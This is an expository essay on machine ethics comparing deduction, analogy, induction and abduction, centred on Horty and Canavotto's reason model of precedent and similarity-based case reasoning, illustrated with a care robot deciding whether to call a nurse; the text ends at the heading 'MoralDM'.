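# Analogy, Induction and Abduction in Machine Ethics

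## Deduction, analogy, induction and abduction in a machine's ethical reasoning

Machine ethics is the study of how to build artificial agents that act in ethically acceptable ways by their own reasoning. It draws on computer science and moral philosophy, and it is narrower than technology ethics, which covers how people should design, sell and use machines. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 systems, defines the field using the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An autopilot is an implicit ethical agent because its designers made it safe but it holds no ethical knowledge. An explicit ethical agent uses such knowledge to choose what to do, and the survey covers only systems of this kind.

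A natural way to build a machine that reasons about ethics is to write down moral rules and have the machine deduce what they require. Tolmeijer and colleagues list problems with this approach. If the machine must follow a rule strictly, its designers have to write in every exception, which makes the rule extremely long. Two rules can also require incompatible actions, either in general or only in certain situations. Ranking the rules by importance or weighting them lets the program choose between them, but someone still has to find the right order, and the method assumes that the designers have already thought of every rule that matters.

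In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy distinguishes two readings of a moral principle to explain why conflict is so awkward for rules. Read as an absolute principle, "don't break your promises" means that every act of promise-breaking is wrong overall, whatever else favours it. If two absolute principles conflict, so that one makes an action wrong and the other makes it right, at least one of them is false. Read as a contributory principle, the same words mean only that breaking a promise counts against an action. Other features may count in its favour, so conflict becomes an ordinary part of moral life. However, contributory principles don't settle whether an action is right or wrong overall.

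A consideration, or reason, is a fact that counts for or against an action without settling the matter alone. A ranking is an ordering of considerations, possibly incomplete, that determines which outweigh which when they conflict. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) give an example in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*. You have promised not to touch a cake, and a starving child is standing next to you. The promise is a reason against handing over the cake, the child's need is a reason for it, and the need seems weightier. W. D. Ross, who described morality in 1930 as a set of "prima facie duties", attributed such verdicts to moral intuition, which gives an engineer no procedure to implement. Two recent designs, *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), instead give the agent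 an explicit order of priority among its moral rules, written in default logic, a formal logic of rules that hold unless something blocks them. The agent can then settle conflicts, but how well it does so depends on where the order came from.

### Four forms of inference

Deduction is inference in which true premises guarantee the conclusion. Suppose it is always wrong to read another person's letters without permission, and Ben is about to read his sister's letter without permission. Then Ben is about to do something wrong, and no further discovery about Ben or the letter can change that as long as both premises are true. All the moral content is in the general premise. A purely deductive system, as Tolmeijer and colleagues describe it, derives only what follows from its stored statements and its inputs, so it cannot produce a ranking that nobody has put in.

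Analogy uses the verdict on one case to reach a verdict on a relevantly similar case. Suppose Ben's sister has left her phone unlocked on the kitchen table. Ben has no rule about phones, but he accepts that opening her letters would be wrong and sees that her messages matter to her in much the same way, so he concludes that he should leave the phone alone. In the general pattern given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), a source case S resembles a target case T in certain known respects and has a further feature Q, so T plausibly has Q or something like it. The psychologist Dedre Gentner, in *Analogy* (2025), defines analogy by the system of relations that two situations share, whether or not their parts are alike, so the phone does not have to look like a letter.

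Courts routinely reason by analogy, and their decisions show how much depends on which similarities are relevant. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The consumer had had no chance to examine the contents. A later decision extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. The principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane. The analogy failed because, unlike the consumer, he had been able to examine the crane and even knew of the defects.

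Enumerative induction goes from observed instances to a general rule or to the next instance. Ben has heard his friends discuss two dozen people who secretly read a partner's messages, and the friends condemned every one of them. He expects them to condemn the next. To conclude that such reading is wrong, he also has to assume that his friends' judgments are a decent guide to right and wrong, and hearing more of their judgments does not support that assumption.

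Abduction means inferring a hypothesis because it would explain what is given, or explain it best. Ben's friends condemn opening letters, listening at doors and tracking a partner's phone, yet they see nothing wrong in reading a postcard pinned to the office noticeboard. One hypothesis that would explain all these judgments is that they value people's control over who learns about their private lives. Nobody stated that value, and it bears on cases the friends never discussed, such as a medical file left open on a desk.

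Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who introduced the term "abduction", used it to mean generating hypotheses, while most current writers use it to mean justifying them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) explains. A machine that worked back from judgments to values would have to do both, since it can only choose among explanations it has come up with. The line between abduction and induction is not sharp. Someone who has seen many grey elephants and no others may infer that all elephants are grey because that would best explain the observations, and this counts as abduction even though it starts from observed frequencies. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes the two by whether the reasoner appeals to explanation at all or only to frequencies. The philosopher Gilbert Harman went further and treated induction as a special type of abduction.

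### How a new fact can remove a conclusion

Ben's analogy between the phone and the letters looked sound. But if he then learns that his sister has been missing since yesterday and that the phone may show where she went, he can no longer conclude that he should leave it alone, although everything he believed before is still true. His conclusion was defeasible, meaning that he had good grounds for it at the time but had to be ready to withdraw it if he learned more.

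In deduction, Ben cannot keep both premises of his earlier argument and drop the conclusion, even if one of the sister's letters might show where she is. To drop it, he has to give up the claim that reading letters without permission is always wrong, or add an exception and revise the claim again when another unexpected case arises. Logicians call the underlying property monotony. A form of inference is monotonic if, whenever a conclusion φ follows from a set of premises Σ, φ also follows from Σ ∪ Σ′, the same premises with any others added. Deductive consequence has this property, but defeasible inference lacks it and is therefore also called "non-monotonic".

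The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of the same failure outside ethics. Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a terrible row, and someone has just seen them jogging together. The best explanation is that they have made up. Then the observer learns that they are former business partners who still have financial matters to discuss. Both premises remain true, but reconciliation may no longer be the best explanation, so it can no longer be inferred from them.

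Sources differ on which inferences count as defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* reserves the term for inferences from rough generalisations that permit exceptions, such as "birds fly". It excludes analogy, induction and abduction, but describes the exclusion as partly artificial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) also counts inductive generalisation and inference to the best explanation as defeasible. The wider use fits machine ethics better, because a new fact can overturn a precedent or a principle learned from examples just as it can overturn a rough generalisation.

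### Outweighing and undercutting

Ben has a strong reason to look at the phone when the sister is missing. Suppose instead that she is safe at work and calls to ask him to read her an address from her messages. He may look in both cases, but for different kinds of reasons. In the emergency, her privacy still counts against looking but her safety matters more, whereas her permission means that her privacy is no longer a reason against looking.

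Philosophers call the emergency a case of outweighing, or rebutting, and the permission a case of undercutting. An undercutter is a fact that cancels the force of a reason instead of outweighing it. The distinction comes from the epistemologist John Pollock. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) illustrates it with two examples. In the first, you have arranged to meet Emma for lunch, and on the way you find your friend Max drowning in a canal. The reason to rescue Max outweighs the reason to meet Emma. In the second, Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird, and Rachael then tells you that Eric cannot reliably tell birds from other objects. Rachael's statement removes your reason for thinking that Tweety is a bird without giving you a reason to think that he isn't.

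Alcaraz and colleagues stress that an outweighed reason keeps its normative force. If Max scrambles out of the canal unaided, you should go to lunch after all, and if you do have to rescue him, you owe Emma an explanation. But if Emma had released you from the promise, it would no longer give you a reason to go, and you would have nothing to explain. Alcaraz and colleagues also describe facts that change a reason's weight by degrees, with attenuators reducing it and amplifiers increasing it.

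A machine therefore needs more than a list of how strong its reasons are. A program that only compares weights can represent the case of the drowning friend but not that of the unreliable witness, where there is no stronger reason on the other side. Nair and Horty find a further difficulty for the idea that all moral reasoning is weighing. Reasons need to be weighed against each other only when they favour incompatible actions, and there may be reasons both for and against thinking that you can rescue Max and still make it to lunch. The agent has to settle whether it can do both before it starts weighing.

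### Hand-coded, learned and hybrid designs

Allen, Smit and Wallach proposed in 2005 the classification of designs that most of the field still uses. In a top-down design, people write moral knowledge into the machine in symbolic form. Anyone can read this knowledge, but the people who write it have to foresee every way context might matter. In a bottom-up design, a program learns from examples. Alcaraz and colleagues cite Delphi, a neural network trained on moral judgments written in ordinary language. It handled unfamiliar situations impressively, but it is unclear what such systems have learned. Hybrid designs combine the two approaches. In GenEth, an early hybrid by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, experts name the ethically relevant features of a domain and decide a set of dilemmas, and the program then induces a readable principle from their decisions. Most of the systems that Tolmeijer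 and colleagues counted in 2020 were top-down, and a little under a quarter were hybrids. The forms of inference do not correspond exactly to the designs, since the survey classifies reasoning from stored cases as top-down although a stored case is also an example to learn from.

### The care robot

The methods can be compared on one small problem. A care robot must decide whether to call a nurse to a patient. Two considerations favour calling: a missed dose of medicine will cause harm (*h*), and the patient is confused (*c*). Two count against it: the patient refuses to have the nurse called (*r*), and the robot promised the patient privacy (*p*). People whose judgment the designers trust have already decided two cases and given their reasons. Two new cases are undecided.

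| Case | For calling | Against calling | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided case 1 | *h* | *r* | Call | *h* |
| Decided case 2 | *c* | *r*, *p* | Do not call | *r* and *p* together |
| New case A | *h*, *c* | *r* | Open | |
| New case B | *h* | *r*, *p* | Open | |

In the example, each consideration always counts on the same side. This simplification is debatable for *c*, the patient's confusion. A nurse might well see confusion more as a reason to give the patient's refusal less weight than as a reason to call, which would make confusion an attenuator or even an undercutter.

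The robot cannot avoid the problem by doing nothing. Some writers hold that a machine should not act on its own where people disagree about what is right, but Tolmeijer and colleagues answer that a decision not to act also has a moral side. In this case, not acting means deciding not to call. The robot also cannot deduce an answer from the record. Case A adds confusion to the facts of case 1, and case B adds the promise. The two verdicts concern particular patients, and nothing about a third patient follows from them without a further premise about how verdicts carry over from one patient to another.

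Researchers disagree about where that premise should come from. Some look to the common law, where each decision and the reason for it bind later decisions. Ilaria Canavotto applied this approach to a robot childminder in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023), a talk at the University of Maryland. On this view, cases 1 and 2 have already fixed part of the ranking, and in A and B the robot may do anything consistent with that part. Others would have the robot measure how similar each new case is to the old ones and apply the verdict from the closest match.

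Two cases are very few, so a third group would collect many more. The Andersons' project site, Machine Ethics, describes finding cases on which people agree, working out the relevant features and duties from them, and forming a principle that balances the duties when they conflict. Alcaraz and colleagues instead estimate numerical weights for the reasons. Advocates of abduction would ask what the people who decided cases 1 and 2 must care about for both verdicts to make sense, then apply those values to A and B.

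An opposing view to all of these is that designers should write the rules and their priorities themselves and let exceptions block a rule where it does not fit. Particularists, who hold that moral judgment does not depend on general principles, doubt that a ranking drawn from one set of patients has any authority over the next.

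## Ranking reasons by precedent

John Horty, a philosopher and logician at the University of Maryland, and his colleague Ilaria Canavotto propose that a machine could acquire its ranking of reasons the way common-law courts develop law. These courts build it up one decision at a time, rather than working from a code that a legislature wrote in advance.

This approach is attractive for machine ethics because nobody has to foresee every exception or rank all moral considerations before the machine starts work. People only have to decide particular cases and give their reasons, as parents and nurses do every day. Several people can contribute decisions without any of them having the whole ranking in mind, and they need not share the same values as long as they respect each other's decisions. Horty also argues that following precedent is a rational way, though perhaps not the single best one,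 to combine many people's values into one ordering of reasons.

Horty holds that people reason from precedent all the time outside the courts. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (2023), Canavotto and Horty explain that they study legal reasoning to understand normative reasoning in general, and that they expect the results to be useful in the ethics of AI.

### How a decision ranks reasons

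Horty's theory is the reason model of precedent, which he developed from a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. An early paper by Horty and the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon, *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, presents the general idea that a court must decide consistently with how earlier courts assessed the balance of reasons. Making this precise requires definitions of a factor, a reason, a rule and a case.

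A factor is a relevant fact that always favours the same side. The care robot case has four: the missed dose (*h*), the patient's confusion (*c*), the refusal (*r*) and the promise of privacy (*p*). Someone has to supply the factors to the model.

A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side. Both {*h*} and {*h*, *c*} are reasons for calling. A reason that contains every factor in another reason for the same side is at least as strong, so {*h*, *c*} is at least as strong as {*h*}. The model has no other assumptions about strength, so any ranking between a reason for calling and a reason against it must come from decided cases.

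A rule links a reason to a side, as in {*h*} → call. Such a rule is defeasible, because other reasons may outweigh the missed dose.

A case has three parts: the facts, a rule whose reason is among those facts, and the outcome that the rule supports. A case base is a set of cases. The robot's case base has two:

- Case 1: facts {*h*, *r*}; rule {*h*} → call; outcome: call.
- Case 2: facts {*c*, *r*, *p*}; rule {*r*, *p*} → do not call; outcome: do not call.

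People who decide a case show how they rank the reasons in it. In case 1 they knew that the patient had refused, and they had the nurse called anyway because of the missed dose. They must have thought the missed dose more important than the refusal. The reason model turns this thought into a definition. Every reason for the losing side that was present in the case ranks below the stated reason, and also below any stronger version of the stated reason. In symbols, let X be the facts of the case and R the stated reason. For a reason U on the losing side and a reason V on the winning side,

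U < V if and only if U ⊆ X and R ⊆ V.

The condition U ⊆ X limits the ranking to reasons the decision-makers faced. They didn't consider a promise of privacy in case 1, so the case has no bearing on how a promise compares with a missed dose. The condition R ⊆ V extends the ranking to any V that contains R. If a missed dose alone outweighs a refusal, then a missed dose together with confusion does too.

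For the robot's record, the definition gives {*r*} < {*h*} and {*r*} < {*h*, *c*} from case 1, and {*c*} < {*r*, *p*} from case 2. The ordering for the whole case base combines these relations. It is far from complete, and the robot can't use it to determine, for instance, whether confusion alone outweighs a refusal.

A case base is inconsistent if it ranks some reason U below V and also ranks V below U. The robot's case base is consistent. In a new case, the model permits the robot to make a decision for a particular reason if adding that decision and its reason would keep the case base consistent. If all the permitted decisions favour the same side, the outcome is forced.

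### The care robot's new cases

The facts of case A are {*h*, *c*, *r*}, and the only possible reason for not calling is the refusal, {*r*}. If the robot relied on {*r*}, it would rank every reason for calling in A below {*r*}, including {*h*}. But case 1 already ranks {*r*} below {*h*}, so the case base would become inconsistent, and the robot must therefore call.

It can still choose its reason for calling. If it calls because of the missed dose, it adds nothing to the ranking. No earlier decision ranks {*c*} below {*r*}, so it may also call because of the confusion alone, but that would add {*r*} < {*c*} to the ranking. It would then have to call a nurse to any confused patient who refuses, unless a further factor against calling was present.

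The facts of case B are {*h*, *r*, *p*}, which leaves the robot four possible decisions.

| Decision in case B | Stated reason | Ranking the decision implies | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | *h* | {*r*, *p*} < {*h*} | Yes |
| Do not call | *r* | {*h*} < {*r*} | No: case 1 implies {*r*} < {*h*} |
| Do not call | *p* | {*h*} < {*p*} | Yes |
| Do not call | *r* and *p* | {*h*} < {*r*, *p*} | Yes |

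The robot may call the nurse or not, but it may not leave the nurse uncalled merely because the patient refused. Case 2 doesn't help, because its decision-makers ranked the refusal and the promise together above confusion, and the new patient isn't confused.

The robot's choice of reason also affects later cases. Suppose it doesn't call the nurse and cites only the promise. The next patient has missed a dose and been promised privacy but hasn't refused anything. The robot must again not call, because it has ranked {*h*} below {*p*}. If it had cited both the refusal and the promise, it could decide this case either way. A reason with fewer factors binds more future cases, so a cautious decision-maker would cite more facts.

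When precedent leaves both outcomes open, a judge relies on ordinary judgment about which reasons matter more. The robot has no such judgment unless its designers provide it by some other method. They could have the robot refer open cases to people and store the answers, which would fill gaps in the ranking as they arise. This works less well in case B, because the robot would have to call the nurse to ask whether it should call the nurse.

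### Distinguishing a precedent

In law, a court distinguishes a precedent when it declines to follow it because the new case differs in some important way. The robot distinguishes case 1 if it relies on the promise in case B. The legal scholar Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, states that if the precedent's stated reason applies to the new case, a court deciding the other way must cite a reason that includes at least one factor missing from the precedent. The refusal alone doesn't meet this requirement because it was already present in case 1, where it was outweighed, but the promise does because it is new in case B.

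Many legal theorists instead describe the same practice as the rewriting of rules. Horty explains their view with a household example. Jack and Jo have two children, Emma, nine, and Max, twelve. The parents have agreed to treat each other's decisions as precedents. One evening Emma asks Jo if she can stay up and watch television. Emma has done her chores and homework but hasn't finished her dinner. Jo says yes, because Emma is now nine. The household now seems to have a rule that children aged nine or over may stay up and watch television.

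The next day Max asks Jack for the same thing. Like Emma, he has done his chores and left some of his dinner, but Jack refuses because Max hasn't done his homework. Max can object that he is over nine, and he would be right if rules from precedents were strict. On what Horty calls the standard model, Jack may narrow the rule so that children of nine or over can stay up unless they haven't done their homework.

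Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, argued that a rule can bind later courts even though they can change it, because they may change it only under two conditions. They may only add restrictions, and the narrowed rule must still support the original outcome in the case that introduced it and in any later cases that relied on it. Jack's version of Jo's rule meets both conditions. He couldn't have changed the rule to "girls can stay up and watch television", because that would let a seven-year-old girl stay up, which Jo's rule didn't. He also couldn't have limited it to children who have finished their dinner, because that would exclude not only Max but also Emma, whom Jo had let stay up.

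Horty proves that the Raz/Simpson conditions are equivalent to the reason model. This explains why a court should follow them even when it could improve a rule in some other way, a restriction that otherwise looks a little arbitrary. When Jo let Emma stay up, she ranked an unfinished dinner below being nine. Jack can't cite Max's dinner without reversing that ranking, but he can cite the homework, since Jo never had to weigh missing homework against anything. So the conditions allow a court to depart from a rule exactly where earlier courts haven't ranked the reasons.

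The equivalence is convenient for a programmer because a machine that stores cases only has to add to an ordering of reasons, instead of rewriting its rules with every new exception. Horty has also shown how to express the model in default logic.

### When two cases share no facts

Real cases rarely repeat the same basic facts, which seems to limit what a small case base can settle. Canavotto and Horty extend the model by adding intermediate factors, more abstract features that basic facts support and that in turn support the outcome. Their example again involves Emma and Max. Emma has folded her clothes and handed in her homework, but she has thrown her toys on the floor and been inattentive in class. When she asks for ice cream, Jo reasons that Emma tidied her room and so behaved at home, that she misbehaved at school, and that behaving at home matters more, so Jo lets her have it.

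Max, who has made his bed but interrupted his teacher, then asks Jack for ice cream. Neither fact occurred in Emma's case, so Jack may refuse if the precedent is only that folded clothes outweigh scattered toys and inattention in class. But making the bed counts as behaving at home, and interrupting the teacher counts as misbehaving at school. Jo has already ranked behaving at home above misbehaving at school, so Jack must say yes.

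Recording the steps between facts and verdict can also prevent a mistaken inference. In a variant, Jo decides that Emma did not misbehave at school, because handing in her homework outweighed her inattention, and then lets her have ice cream for behaving at home. A record without the intermediate steps would imply that folding clothes outweighs inattention in class, a comparison Jo never made. It would then require giving ice cream to another child who folded his clothes but was inattentive and handed in no homework.

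Bench-Capon objects that intermediate factors have no legal standing. In the systems he discusses, knowledge engineers introduced them to describe how judges had resolved issues, and he finds no suggestion that judges use or would acknowledge them. Canavotto and Horty concede that he may be right about those areas of law, but reply that they are interested in normative reasoning more widely.

For a care robot the concession is minor, because a nurse who explains a decision will often mention something more general than the missed dose, such as danger to the patient. If the people who decided case 1 had given danger as their reason, the case would also cover a patient who refuses help while trying to walk on a broken hip. It would not automatically cover a patient who has missed a vitamin tablet. Someone would first have to decide whether missing the tablet is dangerous, and that decision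 would become a precedent too.

### Precedents that conflict

The definition of a permitted decision assumes that the case base is consistent. Courts can't count on that, and neither can a hospital that collects decisions from many nurses. If the case base already contains a contradiction, no new decision can leave it consistent, so the definition would forbid the robot to do anything.

Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022) works out a repair that Horty had suggested. The repair requires a decision to add no new inconsistency to the case base, rather than to keep the case base consistent. An inconsistency is a pair of reasons that the case base ranks both ways, and a decision may repeat one that is already there. For a consistent case base, this requirement amounts to the original definition.

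A third case in the robot's record illustrates the effect. Another nurse faced the facts of case 1, a missed dose and a refusal, and decided not to call because of the refusal. The case base now contains both {*r*} < {*h*} and {*h*} < {*r*}, so if another patient arrives with exactly these facts, the robot may call or not call.

In A, the robot still has to call the nurse. If it relied on the refusal, it would rank {*h*, *c*} below {*r*}. This would create a new conflict, because case 1 implies the reverse and case 3 did not involve a confused patient. In B, the robot now has to refrain from calling. If it called because of the missed dose, it would rank {*r*, *p*} below {*h*}. This would also create a new conflict, because case 3 implies that {*h*} ranks below {*r*}, and therefore below the stronger {*r*, *p*}, and no earlier decision ranks a missed dose above a refusal and a promise together.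 In effect, the two conflicting precedents cancel out, so the patient's confusion decides A and the promise decides B.

That pattern is sensible, but it also means one nurse's disputed decision has settled case B, which was open before. The model gives every precedent the same standing, even if the person who made it was careless or inexperienced. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) adds the hierarchy of courts and the order in which cases were decided, so that some earlier cases are no longer binding. A hospital could similarly give priority to a senior nurse's decisions, but it would then need to justify the hierarchy.

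Canavotto proves that some decision is always permitted, whatever the case base contains, so the robot never faces contradictory obligations. In any situation, it must call, must not call, or may do either.

Canavotto also shows that a machine can check whether a decision is permitted without excessive computation. Applying the definition directly means checking every pair of opposing reasons. With *m* factors on one side and *n* on the other, there are 2^(*m*+*n*) such pairs, or over a million for ten factors on each side. Her shortcut uses only the decided cases. A precedent for the opposite outcome defeats a proposed decision if the precedent's stated reason is present in the new case and the reason now offered was present in the precedent. A precedent for the same outcome supports the decision if its stated reason is part of the reason now offered and the precedent included all the opposing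 factors in the new case. The model forbids a decision exactly when at least one precedent defeats it and none supports it. With *p* precedents for the opposite outcome and *q* for the same one, this takes at most *p* + 2*q* comparisons, so thirty precedents against and twenty in favour would need no more than seventy.

One of Canavotto's examples applies this test to a tax dispute. Mr A and Mrs B had each moved abroad and wanted to change their tax domicile. Both had permanent jobs in the new country but had spent only a month there. Mr A lost because of the short stay. Mrs B, who had also opened a bank account there, won because of her job, so the two decisions conflict. Mr C then applies with a job abroad, a one-month stay and a house in his home country. Mr A's case defeats any decision in Mr C's favour, and Mrs B's case can't support one because she had no house in her home country,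 so Mr C has to lose.

When conflicting precedents leave both outcomes open, Canavotto suggests preferring one decision to another if fewer precedents defeat it and at least as many support it. This doesn't settle the case of another patient who has missed a dose and refuses, because one precedent favors each side. She also leaves open which outcome is better when some decisions for each side beat some for the other.

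### Verdicts without reasons

The reason model relies on decision-makers to say why they decided as they did. The result model is simpler and does not use their reasons. It holds that precedent forces an outcome only a fortiori, when the new case is at least as strong for that outcome as the old one. The new case must contain every factor that favoured the winning side in the precedent, and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked.

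Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* gives a test for the reason model when the case base is consistent. For a precedent to force the outcome of a new case, the new case must contain every factor in the precedent's stated reason and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. Unlike the result model, the reason model doesn't require the winning side's other factors, which the decision-makers didn't cite. If they cited all of that side's factors, the two models force the same outcomes.

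This is true of the robot's two original cases. The result model also requires the robot to call in A and leaves B open, although it doesn't restrict which reasons the robot may give in B. To separate the models, suppose that the people who decided case 2 had cited only the promise, and that a new patient is confused and has received the promise but hasn't refused. The reason model forbids the robot to call, because the robot's teachers have ranked {*c*} below {*p*}. The result model leaves the outcome open, because the refusal in case 2 might have made the difference.

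A machine can use the result model with only a list of facts and verdicts, without relying on people's explanations of their own decisions. However, each precedent settles fewer cases, and if a decision-maker has said that the promise was enough, her statement has no effect.

### Does the reason model collapse into the result model?

Mullins develops an argument that a court's stated reason doesn't bind anyone, because appeal courts sometimes avoid a precedent by reading it more narrowly than the original court wrote it. They point to a fact that the earlier court didn't cite and treat it as necessary to the result.

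In his first example, an airline refuses to carry a passenger's crocodile. The court finds no discrimination because the animal is a safety or hygiene risk, even though it is on a leash or in a cage. In the second, the animal is a dog that is also restrained and a risk, but it is the passenger's assistance animal. The first decision ranked the risk above the restraint, so the court can't use the restraint as its reason to find for the passenger. That decision still allows it to find for the passenger on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal, and it does so.

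A later case involves a passenger with an unleashed assistance dog. Under the reason model, this passenger must win because a court has already ranked being an assistance animal above the risk. But a reluctant court could reinterpret the earlier decision as depending on the dog being both an assistance animal and restrained, in which case the precedent would no longer apply.

A court can repeat the move. Suppose that in another precedent a passenger had bought a separate ticket for an assistance dog, and the court again cited only the dog's status as an assistance dog. The reluctant court reinterprets this decision as depending on the ticket. If courts may do this to every case, each stated reason can expand until it includes all the factors on the winning side. Mullins proves that the reason model then forces exactly the same outcomes as the result model.

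One reply is that the court could treat the absence of a leash as a factor in the airline's favour, and so distinguish the precedent in the ordinary way. Mullins accepts this for the dog but not in general. If a company sues a rival for stealing its trade secrets, evidence that the rival bribed an employee helps the company, but the absence of a bribe doesn't help the rival. A court also may not know whether the dog was on a leash, and it shouldn't treat ignorance as proof that the dog wasn't. A care robot with no record of a refusal would face the same difficulty, since the patient may have been asleep when the robot asked.

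Horty replies that narrowing a precedent in this way is a form of overruling, so a court bound by the precedent may not do it. Mullins partly agrees, because reinterpretation removes something from the ranking, while distinguishing adds to it, and a court needs special authority to remove anything. But he thinks "overruling" alone is too strong a word, because the reinterpreting court must keep the facts and outcome of the old case. He calls the practice constrained overruling and would limit it to courts that also have the power to overrule.

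Mullins adds that surrounding cases make reinterpretation harder. Suppose a court must reinterpret related cases together, and cases are related if they share a stated reason and at least one opposing factor. Since the dog with the ticket was not restrained, the court can't then say that the assistance dog had to be. Mullins is inclined to see this as a demand of coherence and not as a strict legal limit. A court that reinterpreted one case and left the other alone would be acting within its powers but would look unprincipled.

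The collapse argument seems to me to be a problem only for law, since a program applies the reason in its records and its designers can deny it the ability to change that reason. But the people who maintain the case base can change it, and they may often have good grounds to, because a nurse who gives a reason in a hurry can easily leave out something that mattered. Each time they add the missing facts to a stated reason, the robot's record moves a little closer to the result model.

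A separate problem arose with facts that come in degrees. A dose can be an hour or a day late, and a patient can be slightly or severely confused. When Horty extended the reason model to such facts, which he calls dimensions, he was surprised to find that it again forced only the decisions that the result model forces. *Modifying the reason model* (Horty, 2020) proposes a revision that keeps the two models distinct.

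Prakken returns to the tax domicile example to show the flaw in Horty's earlier version. A court allows a change of domicile for someone who spent 30 months abroad and earned 60 per cent of their income there, and it rules that 12 months would have been enough. The next applicant has spent 24 months abroad and earned 75 per cent of their income there. Under Horty's earlier version, the precedent didn't require the court to allow this change of domicile, because 24 months is less than 30, even though it is more than the 12 months the court had ruled sufficient.

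Prakken worries that the revised version is still hard to apply, because it is often unclear whether a particular value counts for or against an outcome. In his alternative, designers only have to say which direction of change favours which side, and the court's rule sets a threshold on every dimension. With thresholds of 12 months and 60 per cent, the new applicant succeeds. A nurse would therefore have to say how late a dose must be, and how confused the patient must be, before the robot should call. Prakken acknowledges that his version can express less than Horty's.

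### The robot childminder

Canavotto and Horty are working on the project with Eric Pacuit. In her summary of it, Canavotto calls the approach hybrid and presents a robot childminder as a possible application. The summary appears in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), a report on a seminar held in April 2023.

In a household like Jack and Jo's, such a robot might store the parents' decisions with their reasons. When a child asked for something, it would identify the relevant factors, check which answers the earlier decisions permitted, and agree or refuse accordingly. If they permitted either answer, it could ask a parent and add the reply to its case base. The parents would not have to write a complete set of house rules, and the robot could explain a refusal to Max by naming the decision that required it.

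Nobody appears to have built such a robot. The seminar summary reports no working robot and no trial, and in her Maryland talk the following November Canavotto still described the childminder as one possible application, alongside open questions and work in progress. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses case repositories for language models, but these are a different design. The reason model's support as a method for machines therefore consists of proofs and worked examples. The proofs establish that the ranking behaves well once someone has supplied the factors and the decisions. Only a trial could show how many decisions a family would need to make before the robot could answer most requests without asking.

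## Judging a new case by its similarity to old ones

Under the reason model, precedent does not settle case B. Programs that treat analogy as a matter of degree and apply the verdict of the most similar stored case rarely lack an answer, because one case is nearly always closest.

The simplest measure counts the features that one case has and the other lacks. Case B differs from case 1 only in the promise of privacy, so the distance between them is 1. In case 2 the patient was confused and had not missed a dose, so the distance between B and case 2 is 2. Case 1 is closer, so the robot calls the nurse.

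This count gives every feature the same importance. Designers who reject that assumption can give each feature a weight *w* and add up the weights of the features that differ. For case B this gives

d(B, case 1) = *w*(*p*) and d(B, case 2) = *w*(*h*) + *w*(*c*).

With every weight set to 1, the distances are 1 and 2 as before. If the promise has weight 3, they are 3 and 2, so case 2 is now closer and the robot does not call. The verdict changes whenever *w*(*p*) exceeds *w*(*h*) + *w*(*c*), even though the facts about the patients stay the same. The quality of such a method therefore depends on how well it identifies which differences matter and how much.

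### Structure mapping

A list of features leaves out how the facts are connected. The psychologists Waldmann and Dieterich asked people in 2007 about a bomb that threatens to kill nine guests in a restaurant. In one version, someone can throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest. In the other, someone can throw a guest onto the bomb, which will kill that guest and save the nine. The two feature lists are almost the same, but participants generally accepted the first action and rejected the second. The principle of double effect, an old doctrine in moral philosophy, would explain the difference. It permits harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm, but not as the means of preventing it.

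Gentner's structure-mapping theory (1983) compares cases by their relations. The Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that carries out this comparison, takes two descriptions in formal logic, one of a solved case (the base) and one of a new case (the target). Each description lists the people and things involved, the relations between them, and higher-order relations between whole statements, such as one event causing another.

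Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) illustrate the three steps with an example in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*. In the base, a road-safety programme saves 50 lives a year in one area. Moving the money to another area would save 200 lives there, but the first 50 would be lost. The recorded solution is to leave the money where it is. In the target, a food convoy is on its way to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 in the first camp would die.

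First, the engine aligns the two cases by pairing moving the money with redirecting the convoy, and doing nothing in one case with doing nothing in the other. The first two actions both cause a rescue and some deaths, although money and trucks have little surface resemblance. Where several pairings are possible, the engine chooses the one that preserves the most connected structure, especially relations between relations.

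Second, it scores the match. Long descriptions contain more to match than short ones, so the raw score needs adjusting. Dehghani and colleagues adjusted it for the size of the scenario. A later version of their program divides the raw score by the score the target gets when matched with itself.

Third, the engine projects what the target is missing, which here is a decision. The base contains a decision to do nothing. Since the engine has already paired the two options of doing nothing, it can copy that decision to the target and propose leaving the convoy alone. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, in *MoralDM*, call such a proposal a candidate inference, meaning a conjecture about the target. A good match makes the conjecture worth considering, but the program still needs some test before acting on it.

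A structural description could also help the care robot. Suppose the patient in case B admitted missing the dose only because the robot had promised privacy. Calling the nurse would then use the patient's trust against them. A structural description can record that the promise caused the admission, which a list containing *h*, *r* and *p* cannot do.

### MoralDM

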